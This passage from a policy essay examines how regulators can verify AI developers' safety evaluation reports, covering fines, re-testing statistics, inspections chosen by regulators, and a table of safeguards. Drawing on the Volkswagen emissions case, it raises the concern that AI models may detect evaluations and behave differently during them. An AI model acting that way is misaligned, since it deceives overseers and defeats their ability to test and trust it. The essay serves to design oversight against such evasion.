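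The gain from misreporting probably also grows with the company's size. With a 5% risk of the full 3% fine, the expected penalty is 0.15% of yearly turnover, or about 13 hours of sales. A developer that could release a major model a week earlier might gain much more. Fines alone are therefore unlikely to deter misreporting about an important model unless the regulator re-tests it almost every time. Because there are only a few leading developers, the regulator may be able to do this for the handful of evaluations on which a release depends.

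A regulator is more likely to detect a false report if it repeats the test more thoroughly. Suppose a developer reports that its model obeys 2% of dangerous requests, when the true figure is 6%. If the regulator sends the model 100 similar requests and investigates when it obeys five or more, it would catch the false report about 72% of the time. With 50 requests and a threshold of four, that falls to about 35%. An honest developer's model would still reach the threshold in about one in twenty re-tests of 100 requests, so the result justifies demanding the developer's logs but not imposing a fine.

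Regulators should also choose some of the cases themselves. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Duflo and colleagues, describes another experiment in Gujarat, which doubled inspections at some factories and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance barely improved. Officials already knew which factories were likely to be dirty, and the paper estimates that inspections the officials chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Kalkar and colleagues propose combining random checks of evaluators with checks on important cases and credible complaints. Regulators that know more about AI can gain more from choosing their own cases.

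Repeating a test does not help if the product can detect it and change its behaviour. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software detected the laboratory procedure and reduced pollution during the test. A second laboratory following the same procedure would have got the same result. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road, where one car model produced up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Evaluators told NPR they worry that AI models might behave differently when they detect an evaluation. To catch this, a regulator would need to design new tests or examine records of ordinary use, which takes much more skill than repeating an old test.

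Some safeguards are supported by more evidence than others, and each still requires the oversight body to be able to judge some things for itself.

| Safeguard | Step it protects | Evidence | Skill the body still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the developer selects the evaluator | Running the test | Strong in Gujarat, but only as part of a package; hard to copy with few evaluators | Judging which evaluators are competent to test a given risk |
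| Evaluators get fixed pay from a common fund | Running the test and interpreting it | Gujarat; changes in bond ratings when issuers began to pay | Telling a demanding evaluation plan from an easy one |
| Developers must buy insurance | Interpreting the risk and acting on it | Boiler inspection; little for AI or for catastrophes | Setting the level of cover and spotting exclusions |
| Evaluators get employee-like access | Access | Two short assessments in 2026; OpenAI's new pilots had not reported by late November | Knowing which records matter and noticing which are missing |
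| Evaluators file plans in advance and control their reports | Building the test and publishing it | Heart trials before and after 2000; METR's criticism of Anthropic's report | Comparing reports with plans and judging what redactions conceal |
| A second team re-tests a sample | Running the test and reporting it | Gujarat; foreign auditors open to US inspection | Repeating tests, choosing suspicious cases and designing new tests |
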